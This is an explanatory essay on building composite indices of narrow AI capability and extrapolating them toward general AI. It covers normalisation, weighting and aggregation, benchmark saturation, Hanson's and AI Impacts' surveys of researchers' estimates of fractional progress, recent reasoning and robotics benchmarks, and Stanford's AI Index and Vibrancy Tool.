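# Indices of narrow AI capability and their projection toward general AI

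## What goes into an index of AI capability

An index of AI capability is a single number, calculated from many separate measurements, that people use to track overall progress in AI. The measurements may be test scores, sums of money, counts of scientific papers or researchers' opinions. Once an index covers several years, it is tempting to extend its trend to estimate when it will reach the level of general AI.

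Narrow capability is skill at one kind of task, such as labelling photographs, playing chess or translating from German. General AI (often called AGI, artificial general intelligence) is an AI system that matches people across the whole range of cognitive work, though definitions differ on what that range includes. Hundreds of tests measure narrow capabilities, but no single test measures general AI. An index combines many narrow measurements in the hope that together they can stand in for a general one. It isn't obvious that they can, since the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 could do nothing except play chess.

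Economists have built numbers of this sort for decades, to compare countries on things like competitiveness or sustainability that no single statistic captures. They call them composite indicators. The standard manual is the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), which the international economic organisation wrote with the European Commission's research centre. It is frank that building one owes more to the modeller's craftsmanship than to any agreed scientific rules. The handbook sets out ten steps for comparing countries. A forecast of general AI needs only some of them, and adds one of its own at the end:

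1. Choose the indicators.
2. Normalise them, which means putting measurements in different units on a common scale.
3. Give each a weight, its share of influence on the index.
4. Aggregate them, or combine them into one number.
5. Extend the trend to a threshold, the index value that the forecaster takes to mean general AI.

The first four steps produce an index and the fifth produces a date.

### Choosing the indicators

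Performance indicators measure what AI systems can do. Most are scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. Activity indicators measure the effort devoted to AI through investment, papers, patents and the number of researchers employed. Both kinds exist for each field of AI.

| Field | A performance indicator | An activity indicator |
| --- | --- | --- |
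| Vision | Share of photographs labelled correctly (ImageNet) | Computer-vision papers published in a year |
| Language | Share of exam questions answered correctly across many subjects (MMLU) | Money invested in companies that build language models |
| Reasoning | Share of PhD-level science questions answered correctly (GPQA Diamond) | Researchers employed to work on machine reasoning |
| Robotics | Share of object-handling tasks completed in simulation (RLBench) | Industrial robots installed in a year |

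All four benchmarks appear in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. In robotics, the best success rate on RLBench, which uses a simulated robot, is 89.4%, but robots succeed at only 12% of tasks in real households. A forecaster could therefore treat the field as nearly finished or barely started, depending on which figure they choose.

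Activity indicators are easier to collect but harder to interpret. Stanford HAI counts AI publications by topic, venue and sector. *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026), from the news site The Decoder, reports that private investment in AI in the United States came to $285.9 billion in 2025. Investment on that scale presumably produces some progress, but nobody knows how much. Funding can rise while the systems don't improve, and a cheap new method can raise scores without extra funding.

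Double counting is harder to spot. If two indicators move together because they measure the same thing, that thing gets both their weights. The OECD gives an example from an index of e-business readiness, where the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88. It allows that both could stay in the index, since they might capture different aspects of how firms take up technology. Someone with three competition-mathematics benchmarks on the list has to make the same judgement, and can't make it from correlations alone.

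### Putting them on one scale

Papers come in thousands, investment in billions of dollars and benchmark scores in per cent, so adding them up raw would be meaningless. Minimum-maximum scaling subtracts the lowest value in the data and divides by the range:

scaled value = (value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

If a field published 20,000 papers in its lowest year and 100,000 in its highest, a year with 60,000 papers gets (60,000 − 20,000) / 80,000 = 0.5. Scaling every indicator this way puts them all between 0 and 1. The OECD points out that one extreme value at either end squeezes all the others together. The method also causes a problem for forecasts when the maximum is the highest value so far, because a score of 1 then marks the record to date and does not measure human ability. A new record the next year will either push the index past 1 or force its maker to rescale the whole history.

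Scaling to a human reference score divides the system's score by the score people get on the same test. On ClockBench, a test of reading analogue clocks, the best model in Stanford HAI's report was right 50.1% of the time and people were right 90.1% of the time, so the model scored about 56% of the human level (50.1 / 90.1). On this scale, 100% means parity and 105% means 5% better than people. This is much closer to what a forecaster of general AI wants to know. But the method needs a decent human score, and Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) point out in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* that human baselines are often missing or inconsistently measured. The result also depends on which people sat the test, because the same model can score far above the average adult and below a specialist. The method can't be used for activity indicators such as dollars invested, which have no human score.

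### Weighting and combining

Weights are value judgements whatever method produces them, as the OECD stresses. The methods it lists include statistical techniques that derive weights from correlations in the data, opinion polls, and "budget allocation", in which each expert spreads a fixed number of points over the indicators. Most composite indicators weight everything equally, but this isn't neutral either. If an index gives equal weight to ten language benchmarks and two robotics benchmarks, language makes up 83% of it. Language then counts five times as much as robotics because language tests cost less to make, not because anyone decided that it matters more.

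Then comes the combining. Take a system that scores 80 on one test and 20 on another, with equal weights.

- The arithmetic mean adds the scores and divides by how many there are: (80 + 20) / 2 = 50.
- The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the root, here the square root: √(80 × 20) = 40.
- The minimum keeps only the worst score: 20.

The arithmetic mean is fully compensatory, meaning that a high score on one test makes up for a low score on another at a constant rate. If a system scores 80 on one test and 20 on another, the mean is 50, and ten more points on either test raise it to 55. The geometric mean is only partly compensatory. Ten more points on the weak test raise it from 40 to 49, while ten more on the strong test raise it only to about 42, and a zero on any test makes the index zero. The minimum is not compensatory, so the index would stay at 20 even if the strong score rose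 to 100.

Choosing how to combine test scores into an index also means taking a position on what general AI is. If general AI means matching people across the whole range of abilities, excellent mathematics shouldn't make up for an inability to learn from yesterday's mistakes, and using the minimum score comes closest to that idea. But the index then depends entirely on one test, which may be badly made. The arithmetic mean is less affected by a bad test, but it can also hide a real gap in ability. None of these rules is correct in general, and the choice can considerably change the projected date of general AI.

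### Three shapes of trend

To project a date from an index, a forecaster has to assume the shape of its trend. A linear trend adds the same number of points each year. An exponential trend adds the same percentage each year, so the value doubles at regular intervals. An S-shaped trend starts slowly, speeds up, then flattens towards a ceiling.

A score capped at 100% cannot grow exponentially for long. A score of 20% that doubled every year would reach 80% after two years and an impossible 160% after three. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a 2025 paper on putting different benchmarks on a common scale, starts from the observation that scores generally follow a rough S-curve, both over time and as developers use more computing power.

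The early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential. In the simplest such curve, the logistic, the yearly percentage growth is proportional to the distance left to the ceiling. At 5% of the ceiling, growth is still at 95% of its original rate. It falls to half the original rate at 50% of the ceiling and to a tenth at 90%. An exponential therefore fits data from the bottom of the curve with little visible error, and a straight line fits well around the middle.

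Why an S at all? *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) derives one from simple assumptions. Suppose a task takes T steps, all of which must go right, and the system has a small error L at each step. The chance of completing the task is then about e^(−LT). Now let the error fall steadily as computing power grows. For a task of 100 steps:

| Error per step | Chance of completing the task |
| --- | --- |
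| 0.1 | 0.005% |
| 0.01 | 37% |
| 0.001 | 90% |
| 0.0001 | 99% |

Each row represents the same tenfold improvement, which the paper assumes requires the same multiple of computing power. The benchmark score, however, stays near zero, jumps, and then flattens. A forecaster looking at the jump from 0.005% to 37% would expect explosive progress, and one looking at the last two rows would report that progress had stalled. Both would be mistaking changes in the score for changes in capability. The paper suggests that a steadier scale may underlie the scores, and some indices try to recover it.

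Some indicators have no cap, including investment, chess ratings and the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes with a given success rate. The shape of their growth is an empirical question, and researchers disagree about it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, fitted an exponential curve to its time-horizon data. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fitted several curves to the same data. Its S-shaped curve had by far the lowest error of the paper's three variants, and a lower error than METR's exponential. But the S-shaped model has more adjustable parameters than METR's, and extra parameters nearly always improve the fit to existing data. By the paper's own account, the comparison with METR's curve is not rigorous. The answer also depends on whether there will be another advance on the scale of "reasoning"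 models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and curve-fitting can't determine that.

### When a benchmark stops measuring

A benchmark reaches saturation, the flat top of the S, when the best systems score so near the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates them. Akhtar and colleagues distinguish this from stagnation, where the top systems also have similar scores but fall well short of the maximum, perhaps because the scores are noisy or because every developer has hit the same obstacle. A new method can end stagnation, but once a benchmark is saturated, only a harder test can separate the top systems.

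Akhtar and colleagues measured how common saturation is among 60 text benchmarks for language models. For each benchmark, they divided the gap between the first and fifth best scores by the gap's statistical uncertainty to get a ratio R, then computed exp(−R²). The result is near 1 when the gap is small relative to its uncertainty and near 0 when it is large. Saturation was high or very high (0.7 or above) in 29 of the 60 benchmarks.

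The finding that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated is less certain than it sounds, and I'd trust their ranking by saturation more than the count. To keep a few enormous benchmarks from dominating, the formula calculates uncertainty from the square root of the number of questions. If the top system scores 92% and the fifth 90% on a test of 10,000 questions, the formula uses 100 and gives a saturation score of 0.78, which is high. Using the full 10,000 would give a score of practically zero. When the paper tested the full count across its benchmarks, the ranking stayed largely intact (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same one of five saturation bands. The formula also has no separate term for the level at which scores plateau, so some of the 29 benchmarks counted as saturated may be merely stagnant.

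Other papers use different thresholds for saturation. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) counts a benchmark as saturated once any model reaches 80%, and by that looser standard nearly all the pre-2025 benchmarks in its sample are saturated. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) uses 90%. It tracks the best score to date on 14 benchmarks from 2019 to 2025 and finds that they reach the threshold at different times. The set of benchmarks that are still informative therefore keeps changing, which makes it hard to compare years.

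Scores on a saturated benchmark stay flat, so keeping it in an index slows the index's rise even if the systems are still improving. Replacing it with a harder benchmark immediately lowers the average score, even though no system has got worse.

### Extending a line is the easy part

In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) asked 32 experts which questions and methods the field should prioritize. Fifteen took part, and twelve of them scored the proposals from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility. Extrapolating a trend averaged 4.4 for feasibility, while the question of how best to evaluate overall AI progress averaged 3.0. Each average comes from only a handful of people (six for extrapolation), so the scores are imprecise. But the researchers similarly concluded that extrapolation is simple compared with finding an indicator that has enough data and also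 signals something that matters to decision-makers.

An index should be easy to extrapolate and should show what a model can do, but these two demands conflict. A language model's average error in predicting the next word falls very smoothly as computing power grows, which makes it easy to extrapolate. However, in 2020 nobody understood well what a given error implied about the tasks a model could do. Scores on actual tasks are more meaningful, but they often move in jumps, which makes them harder to extrapolate.

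Chess met both demands. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recall that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in the 1995 edition of their AI textbook, plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onwards, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a machine would pass the human champion in 1997. Russell and Norvig had thirty years of data on a scale with no cap at 100%, and the champion's rating on that scale was the threshold. The agenda noted that no such metric existed for general machine intelligence.

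## Researchers' estimates of how far each subfield has come

When a field has no test that extends to human level, a forecaster can ask its researchers how far it has come. Robin Hanson began with his own estimate in *AI Progress Estimate* (2012), a blog post that he kept adding to until 2017. Hanson is an economist, but he worked as an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993 and had just presented a paper at a conference on probability in AI. He guessed that work in that area had covered 5–10% of the distance to human-level abilities in twenty years, with no noticeable acceleration. A few colleagues there who had been in the field that long roughly agreed.

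Over the next five years, Hanson put the question to researchers he met at conferences, workshops and private events. He wanted them to judge their field as it was understood twenty years earlier, because people looking back can define a field to include only what went well. The table combines his notes with the *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014), a tabulation by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI.

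| Subfield | Who answered | Year | Distance covered in 20 years | Change of pace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability in AI | Hanson and a few colleagues | 2012 | 5–10% | None |
| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell | 2012 | 5% | None |
| Knowledge representation | Murray Shanahan | 2012 | 10% | None |
| Computer-assisted training | Wendy Hall | 2013 | Under 1% | Not given |
| Language | Claire Cardie | 2013 | 20% | Not given |
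| Constraint satisfaction | Boi Faltings | 2013 | Already past human level | Not given |
| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar | 2014 | Under 1% | Faster |
| Early vision in humans | Timothy Meese | 2014 | 5% | Slower |
| Constraint reasoning | Francesca Rossi | 2015 | 10% | Slower |
| No particular subfield | Margaret Boden | 2015 | 5% | Not given |
| Big data analysis | David Kelley | 2015 | 5% | Faster in the last 2–3 years |
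| Constraint satisfaction | Henry Kautz | 2016 | Already past human level | Not given |
| Language | Henry Kautz | 2016 | 10% | Faster in the last 5 years |
| Robotics | Jeff Legault | 2016 | 5% | Faster in the last 5 years |
| Explanations people can understand | Thore Husfeldt | 2017 | Under 0.5% | Not given |

Peter Norvig also answered, but instead of giving a number he said that speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable. His answer is arguably more informative than a percentage, but forecasters can't extrapolate from it.

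The sample consists of researchers Hanson happened to meet. Constraint problems, in which a solution has to satisfy many conditions at once (as in timetabling), appear three times, and language and robotics appear twice each. Computer vision doesn't appear, since Meese studies vision in people. If each estimate has equal weight, constraint problems count three times as much as knowledge representation.

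### From a share to a date

A researcher who says 5% has already done the choosing, scaling and weighting in their head, with human level as 100%, so only the extrapolation is left. If a subfield covers 5% of the distance in 20 years, it moves 0.25% a year, and the remaining 95% takes 95 / 0.25 = 380 years. The general formula is:

years left = 20 / share covered − 20

| Share covered in 20 years | Rate per year | Years left |
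| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 1% | 80 |
| 10% | 0.5% | 180 |
| 5% | 0.25% | 380 |
| 1% | 0.05% | 1,980 |

Because the share is in the denominator, a small difference between two low answers can move the projected date a long way. Going from 10% to 5% adds two centuries. Cardie and Kautz, who both know language processing well, differed by only ten percentage points, but Cardie's answer implies 80 years and Kautz's 180. People also gave these answers in conversation, as round numbers. Hanson's conclusion from them was fairly loose: human-level AI was probably at least a century away at current rates, and maybe a great many centuries.

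### AI Impacts' recalculation

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) made the calculation explicit and applied it to a second, larger survey. In 2016, AI Impacts had asked machine-learning researchers which subfield they had worked in longest, for how many years, and what fraction of the distance to human level the subfield had covered in that time. AI Impacts used 107 of the 111 responses, excluding those that put the fraction at 100% or more. It then counted the years remaining from 2020 and took the median.

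| Whose answers | Number of answers | Median years from 2020 | Date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hanson's respondents | about 15 | 372 | 2392 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 | 2056 |
| 2016 survey, 20 years or more in their subfield | 8 | 142 | 2162 |
| 2016 survey, judging machine learning as a whole | 69 | 32 | 2052 |

The same method gives dates more than three centuries apart. Respondents' experience explains part of the gap. Hanson only asked people with about twenty years in their field. In the 2016 survey, the median was 142 years among people with that much experience, 86 among those with at least ten years, and 24 among those with less than ten. But the 142-year figure is very rough because it comes from eight people.

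Veterans may give later dates because their careers include slower years. Suppose a subfield covered 2% of the distance in fifteen years and another 10% in the next five. A researcher who worked through all twenty years reports 12%, which implies 147 more years at the same rate. A colleague who arrived for the last five reports about 10% of the distance that remained when they arrived, which implies 44. Both have described the history correctly. AI Impacts also considers the possibility that newcomers overrate the progress they've seen. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

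In the last row of the table, researchers who judged machine learning as a whole implied a date 12 years earlier than those who judged a narrow subfield (32 years against 44). AI Impacts points out that this is odd, since machine learning as a whole can hardly reach human level before its parts do. Its counts for the two groups, 69 and 70, also add up to more than the 107 responses it used, so at least one is presumably wrong.

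### The two assumptions

AI Impacts states that all four dates assume that AI progresses at the average rate people have observed so far, and that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level.

The median-subfield rule is a compromise that ignores how far ahead the best subfields are and how far behind the worst ones are. Past success at constraint satisfaction, for example, can't make up for failure at grasping. AI Impacts notes that general AI might need only a few subfields, which would bring the date forward, or might need subfields that don't exist yet. Hanson expects a later date than the median implies. In *The Age of Em*, he reasons that a broadly capable AI probably needs human-level abilities in most subfields, while the median marks the point at which only half have reached that level. In his table, defining "most" as half or three quarters makes little difference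 because so many people said 5%, but waiting for the last few subfields would add well over a thousand years.

With about fifteen answers, a single answer can also shift the median substantially. Mitchell's 2012 estimate of 5% in 20 years implies 20 / 0.05 = 400 years in total. Subtracting those 20 years and the 8 between 2012 and 2020 leaves 372, which is the median. If she had said 10%, the median would have come from Hanson's conference colleagues. At the midpoint of their range (7.5%), it would have been 239 years, which is 133 years shorter.

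The assumption of a constant rate conflicts with what many respondents said. In the 2016 survey, 67% saw progress in their subfield accelerating. Hanson recorded only nine respondents' views on the matter, and four of them (44%) saw acceleration. All four answered between 2014 and 2016, and three of them said the speed-up had come in the previous few years. The respondents from 2012 all reported no acceleration. This looks more like a change in the field between the early and later answers, around the time deep learning took off, than like disagreement.

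The result depends heavily on whether progress accelerates. If the share covered doubles every five years, a subfield at 5% reaches 100% in about 22 years, rather than the 380 years it would take at a constant pace. Katja Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, suggests that some respondents may have had such a curve in mind and still reported no acceleration, because steady exponential growth felt to them like a steady pace. She was trying to explain why researchers who gave a date directly put human-level AI only thirty or forty years away. Her other possible explanations include Hanson's conversational style, which may have drawn answers close to his own view, and the question being too hard for the answers to mean anything. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists framing effects, in which wording changes the answers, among the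 well-documented biases of such surveys.

### What a line over centuries assumes

Critics of Hanson's estimate object that progress in those twenty years depended on rapidly growing resources, and that a straight line assumes the growth continues. Computing became about ten times cheaper every 7.7 years, which makes a factor of 400 over twenty years. The world economy, growing at about 3.5% a year, doubled. If AI kept its share of the economy, researchers ended the period with about 800 times the computing power they started with, or roughly a thousand. "The same rate of progress" then means another thousandfold every twenty years:

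| Projection | Years | Growth in computing power it assumes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 survey, machine learning as a whole | 32 | about 60,000-fold |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 36 | about 250,000-fold |
| 2016 survey, 20 years or more in subfield | 142 | about 10²¹-fold |
| Hanson's respondents | 372 | about 10⁵⁶-fold |

GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI's inputs. Multiplying that by the last row gives around 10⁷⁹ operations. All the sunlight that has ever reached the Earth would power only about 10⁵⁵ bit operations, even if each one used the least energy that physics allows for erasing a bit at room temperature. Evolution produced human intelligence with far less energy. So the 372-year figure can't be right as a continuation of the same trend, which would reach physical limits long before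 then.

The objection is convincing against the 372-year projection, fairly strong against the 142-year one, and much weaker against the two shorter ones. A 250,000-fold increase is very large, but the largest training runs in Epoch AI's data grew about 1,600-fold in the five years between GPT-3 and xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025. By this measure, those five years brought more growth than Hanson's respondents had seen in twenty, and anyone who ties progress to computing power should expect the shares to have risen accordingly.

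A defender of the long estimate could reply that a lack of computing power isn't what holds AI back, and robotic manipulation offers some evidence for this. According to Epoch AI's trend, the computing power used to train manipulation models rose about 85,000-fold between January 2018 and August 2025, but the largest of them typically use only about 1% as much as frontier models in other domains. Developers could use much more and don't, which suggests that they lack something else. The objection to the long estimate therefore disproves a constant rate per year without supplying a better one. It also leaves open what happens when growth in resources slows, as it must at some point. A date projected from a straight line could then turn out too early.

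### Analogical reasoning since 2012

Hanson's answers are old enough to compare with what systems have done since. Mitchell's estimate of 5% in twenty years implies a little over 8% by 2025. That year she co-wrote *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi et al., 2025), a study of the abilities she had been asked about. She and her colleagues tested three AI models on ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules involve simple ideas such as inside and outside, or same and different.

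OpenAI's o3 got 77.1% right when it received the grids as text, and people got 73.0% when they saw them as pictures. When o3 received the grids as pictures, its score fell to 5.6%, or to 29.2% with more help from code it could write and run. Dividing by the human score, as the previous section did with clocks, puts o3 at 106% of human level with text, 8% with pictures, and 40% with pictures and more help from code.

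A high score may also come from the wrong kind of reasoning. The team asked for the rule as well as the answer. In the text condition with code, about 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro instead sorted the shapes by size, then by the number that stood for their colour, and removed the first two. This rule fitted the examples but gave the wrong answer on the new grid.

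If only correct answers that used the intended rule count, o3's score falls to about 55%. The figure for people is between 54% and 68%, because the team couldn't classify the rules behind about 19% of people's correct answers. Even on this stricter count, o3 is close to people when it gets the tasks as text. When it got pictures, o3 stated the intended rule in 40.0% of cases but produced the right grid in only 29.2%, so the score understates what it grasped instead of overstating it.

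Newer work also finds weaknesses, though on smaller models. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each and tested only models with public weights. The best model solved 63% of the grids but got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. It did well on finding a centre (83%) and badly on counting (33%). Chen and Wang (2026), in *ARCANA*, tested more distant analogies, between physical phenomena and changes in a grid, and found that people solve them reliably while language models lag behind. So one can fairly argue that analogical reasoning hasn't reached human level, but it is very hard to argue that it was still at 8% in 2025.

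### Robotic manipulation since 2014

Dollar estimated that grasping had come less than 1% of the way in twenty years, which implies less than 2% by 2026. One might expect the slow estimate to have held up best here, and robots do still perform poorly. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) tested control programs on 18 tasks with real robot arms, such as inserting a charger and hanging up mugs. The best program completed 12.8% of its trials. Human experts steering the same type of arms by remote control completed all of them, so the shortfall lies in the control, not the arms. On 42 simulated tasks, the best program managed 8.8% and the human experts 76%.

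Those results are from July 2026. In October, *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model not specially trained to control robots, had completed 26.9% of RoboDojo, about three times the July record in simulation. On real hardware it succeeded in 40% of attempts without any practice on the tasks, and it was reliable at simply picking things up and putting them down. But it scored only 11.1% on simulated tasks that Zhou and colleagues designed to require exact alignment and coordinated turning.

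How much this counts as progress in manipulation depends on which tasks the benchmark includes. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* found that Astra did best on tasks that need some general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, and struggled with precise movements. If the benchmark had included a couple more precision tasks, a specialised model might have come first. Part of Astra's score therefore reflects progress in language and reasoning, which Hanson's survey counted as other subfields.

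Grasping is still a weak point. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a November 2026 test in which nine AI models controlled a simulated humanoid. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of 100 attempts at household and industrial tasks. None of the nine got any laundry into the washing machine, and they shelved boxes only by pressing them between the palms without closing the fingers.

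According to Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes*, the robot maker Figure claims that its humanoid completed 56% of whole tasks in homes it had never seen, against 12% for household robots in Stanford's report earlier in the year. Figure chose the three tasks (tidying a living room, folding towels and making beds), and nobody has independently reviewed the result.

A success rate doesn't measure how much of the distance to human level has been covered, so none of these figures can show that Dollar's estimate should now be 10% or 40%. But they make under 2% look far too low. Dollar had also told Hanson that progress was accelerating, which the straight-line projection doesn't account for.

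### What remains of the method

Researchers' ranking of the subfields has held up better than their predicted dates. They ranked language well ahead of grasping, and twelve years later a language model can identify what a robot should do but often can't get the robot to do it. Expert judgement also covers subfields that have no decent benchmark, such as producing explanations that people can understand. The estimates are still useful for forecasting which abilities will probably arrive last.

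Researchers' estimates of progress in their subfields can't support a date for general AI, because "5% of the distance" has no unit that a second researcher could check. A better survey would ask several people in each subfield about named tasks, and ask again a few years later. RoboDojo shows how this could work for manipulation. Its human operators establish what the robot arms can do, so anyone can measure how far AI control falls short. The median-subfield rule would still need a separate defence, because better data on each subfield can't settle how many of them general AI requires.

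## The Stanford AI Index: papers, money and people

Paper counts and investment totals are easier to check than researchers' estimates of progress, because anyone can redo the sums. Stanford University's AI Index has collected such figures since 2017. The index grew out of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which the AI researcher Eric Horvitz and his wife Mary endowed. According to Stanford News (2017), the first edition tracked at least 18 measures across universities, industry, open-source software and public interest, and also assessed technical progress.

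Stanford has twice combined such counts into an index of "vibrancy". The first version tracked AI as a whole from year to year, and the current one ranks countries.

### The first vibrancy index

Stanford HAI's *The 2017 AI Index Report* (2017) separates "volume of activity" ("how much") from "technical performance" ("how good"), which correspond to the activity and performance indicators of the first section. The former includes conference attendance and venture capital for AI start-ups, and the latter covers how well computers understand images or prove theorems.

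The vibrancy index used only measures of activity. It combined the number of published AI papers, enrolment in AI courses and venture capital investment (VentureBeat, 2017). Stanford called it exploratory and meant it to measure the "liveliness" of the field. The AI Index (2018) kept the index and again called it exploratory.

The simplest way to combine papers, students and dollars is to set each series to 1 in some base year and average the three. Even with equal weights, the series that has grown most since the base year has the most influence on the average. Suppose papers have tripled, enrolment has grown fivefold and investment tenfold, so the average is (3 + 5 + 10) / 3 = 6. If papers and enrolment then each grow by another 5% while investment falls by a fifth, the average drops to about 5.5, even though two of the three series rose. A different base year could change which series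 has the most influence.

VentureBeat found only two declines in the 2017 report, both slight, in venture capital investment in AI and in the vibrancy index. A decline is reasonable for a measure of how lively the field is, but it would be strange for a measure of how close AI is to human level, because AI systems don't lose abilities when investment falls.

### Ranking countries

Stanford relaunched the index in 2024 as an interactive website. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) defines a country's vibrancy as the level of activity, development and impact of AI technologies within it. It covers 36 countries with 42 indicators, grouped into eight pillars.

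| Pillar | Weight | Share of the index | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research and development | 10 | 28.6% | Papers, citations, patents, notable models, open-source projects |
| Economy | 8 | 22.9% | Investment, newly funded companies, hiring, migration of AI workers |
| Infrastructure | 6 | 17.1% | Supercomputers, semiconductor exports, internet speed |
| Policy and governance | 4 | 11.4% | A national AI strategy, laws passed, mentions in parliament |
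| Responsible AI | 2 | 5.7% | Conference submissions on topics such as fairness and privacy |
| Education | 2 | 5.7% | Degree programmes taught in English |
| Public opinion | 2 | 5.7% | Volume and tone of social media posts |
| Diversity | 1 | 2.9% | Gender balance among AI workers on LinkedIn |

The tool compares countries and wasn't designed to predict when general AI will arrive. None of its 42 indicators is a test score. The closest is a count of the "notable" machine-learning models each country produced, which doesn't measure how good the models were.

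The tool applies minimum-maximum scaling to each indicator, so the leading country gets 100 and the last gets 0. Each pillar score is a weighted average of its indicators, and the index is a weighted average of the pillar scores. Where a country has no data for an indicator, the tool fills in the median of the others.

The default weights come from budget allocation. Four senior members of the AI Index team each distributed weights, and the tool uses the median. Users can set their own with sliders. The four considered education and responsible AI relatively important but gave them low weights because the data cover some countries much better than others. Education's weight of 2 therefore partly reflects this uneven coverage. Three indicators, including the share of job adverts that require AI skills, got a weight of zero for the same reason.

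### The score of the United States

Private investment is one of the ten economy indicators. American AI start-ups received $67.22 billion in 2023, more than those in any other country, so the United States scored 100. Chinese start-ups received $7.76 billion. If the lowest country was close to zero, China's score was about 7.76 / 67.22 × 100 = 11.5. The indicator makes up 15.9% of the economy pillar, which makes up 22.9% of the index, so it is worth at most 3.6 points overall. The United States got all 3.6 points and China got about 0.4.

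Fattorini and colleagues also publish three sub-indices that use the same weights and together cover five of the eight pillars. Multiplying each by its share reconstructs most of the American total:

| Part of the index | Share | US score, 2023 | Points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research and development, infrastructure | 45.7% | 79.20 | 36.21 |
| Economy | 22.9% | 59.27 | 13.55 |
| Policy and governance, public opinion | 17.1% | 63.14 | 10.82 |
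| Responsible AI, education, diversity | 14.3% | about 66 | 9.48 |
| Total | 100% | | 70.06 |

The last part is simply what remains of the published total after subtracting the other three. China came second with 40.17.

Some of the weights on individual indicators are odd. Median internet speed is worth up to 3.71 points, slightly more than the number of notable models (3.67). Having a national AI strategy is a yes-or-no indicator worth 4.4 points, so a government could gain more by publishing a strategy document than by going from no notable models to the most in the world. This weighting makes little sense as a measure of progress in AI, though it may be defensible in a tool for policymakers, who can at least act on it.

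### Why the country index can't be extended

Even with better weights, the index couldn't support a forecast, because the leading country's value is always the maximum on the scale. If every country doubled everything it did, most indicator scores wouldn't change. Private investment in the United States rose to $285.9 billion in 2025, more than four times the 2023 figure, but under the 2024 formula its score would still be 100. China's investment grew by 60%, to $12.4 billion, but its score would fall from 11.5 to about 4.3.

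*The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) extended the data to 2024. Business Standard's *India placed third in global AI vibrancy index after US, China* (2026) reports a score of 78.6 for the United States, up from 70.06. A score of 100 would only mean that one country led the world on every weighted indicator, including internet speed. It would not indicate general AI, even though a rise of 8.54 points a year would take the United States to 100 in the middle of 2027, a date similar to some forecasts of general AI.

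The rise is also hard to interpret because the index changed its method. According to AI Spectrum India's *India Ranks Third in Global AI Vibrancy Index*, the new edition cut the scored indicators from 42 to 23 and the pillars from eight to seven. Infobae's *Cuáles son los 36 países que están liderando el desarrollo* (2026) puts the United Kingdom at 16.64, down from 27.21 in the 2024 edition, and France in 13th place, down from sixth. Some of these declines may be real change between 2023 and 2024, but the new list of indicators must account for part of them, and the published scores don't show how much.

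A forecaster who wants activity data is better off with the raw series.

### Money

Besides the $285.9 billion of private investment, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that 1,953 AI companies in the United States received their first funding in 2025, and that corporate investment worldwide more than doubled.

The private investment series adds up the money that AI start-ups receive, in dollars not adjusted for inflation. Investors provide this money because they expect a return, so the series measures their expectations at least as directly as it measures research. Those expectations can rise because systems have improved or because other investors are buying, and they can collapse without the systems getting any worse.

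The definition also excludes government funds and the money technology companies spend from their own profits, for example on data centres. Stanford HAI warns that the figure for China probably understates the country's spending because it omits government funds. Mergers and acquisitions, which the Vibrancy Tool counts separately, can overstate spending on AI, since most of the money goes to the acquired company's previous shareholders and need not lead to new research.

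The money also buys different things than it used to. AI data centres now have a power capacity of 29.6 gigawatts, comparable to New York state at peak demand, and the United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country. A dollar total combines spending on researchers and computing capacity, which affect progress in different ways and at different speeds. It also combines spending on computers that train new models with spending on computers that serve existing customers, although only training directly produces more capable systems.

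Reasonable indicators of AI activity show different trends, so a forecaster's conclusion depends on which one they choose. American private investment roughly doubled each year between 2023 and 2025, and the computing power behind notable models has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but the number of notable models released fell in 2025.

### Papers

The number of AI publications continued to grow in 2025. China leads in publications, share of citations and patents granted, while the United States produces more of the top models and of the highest-impact patents.

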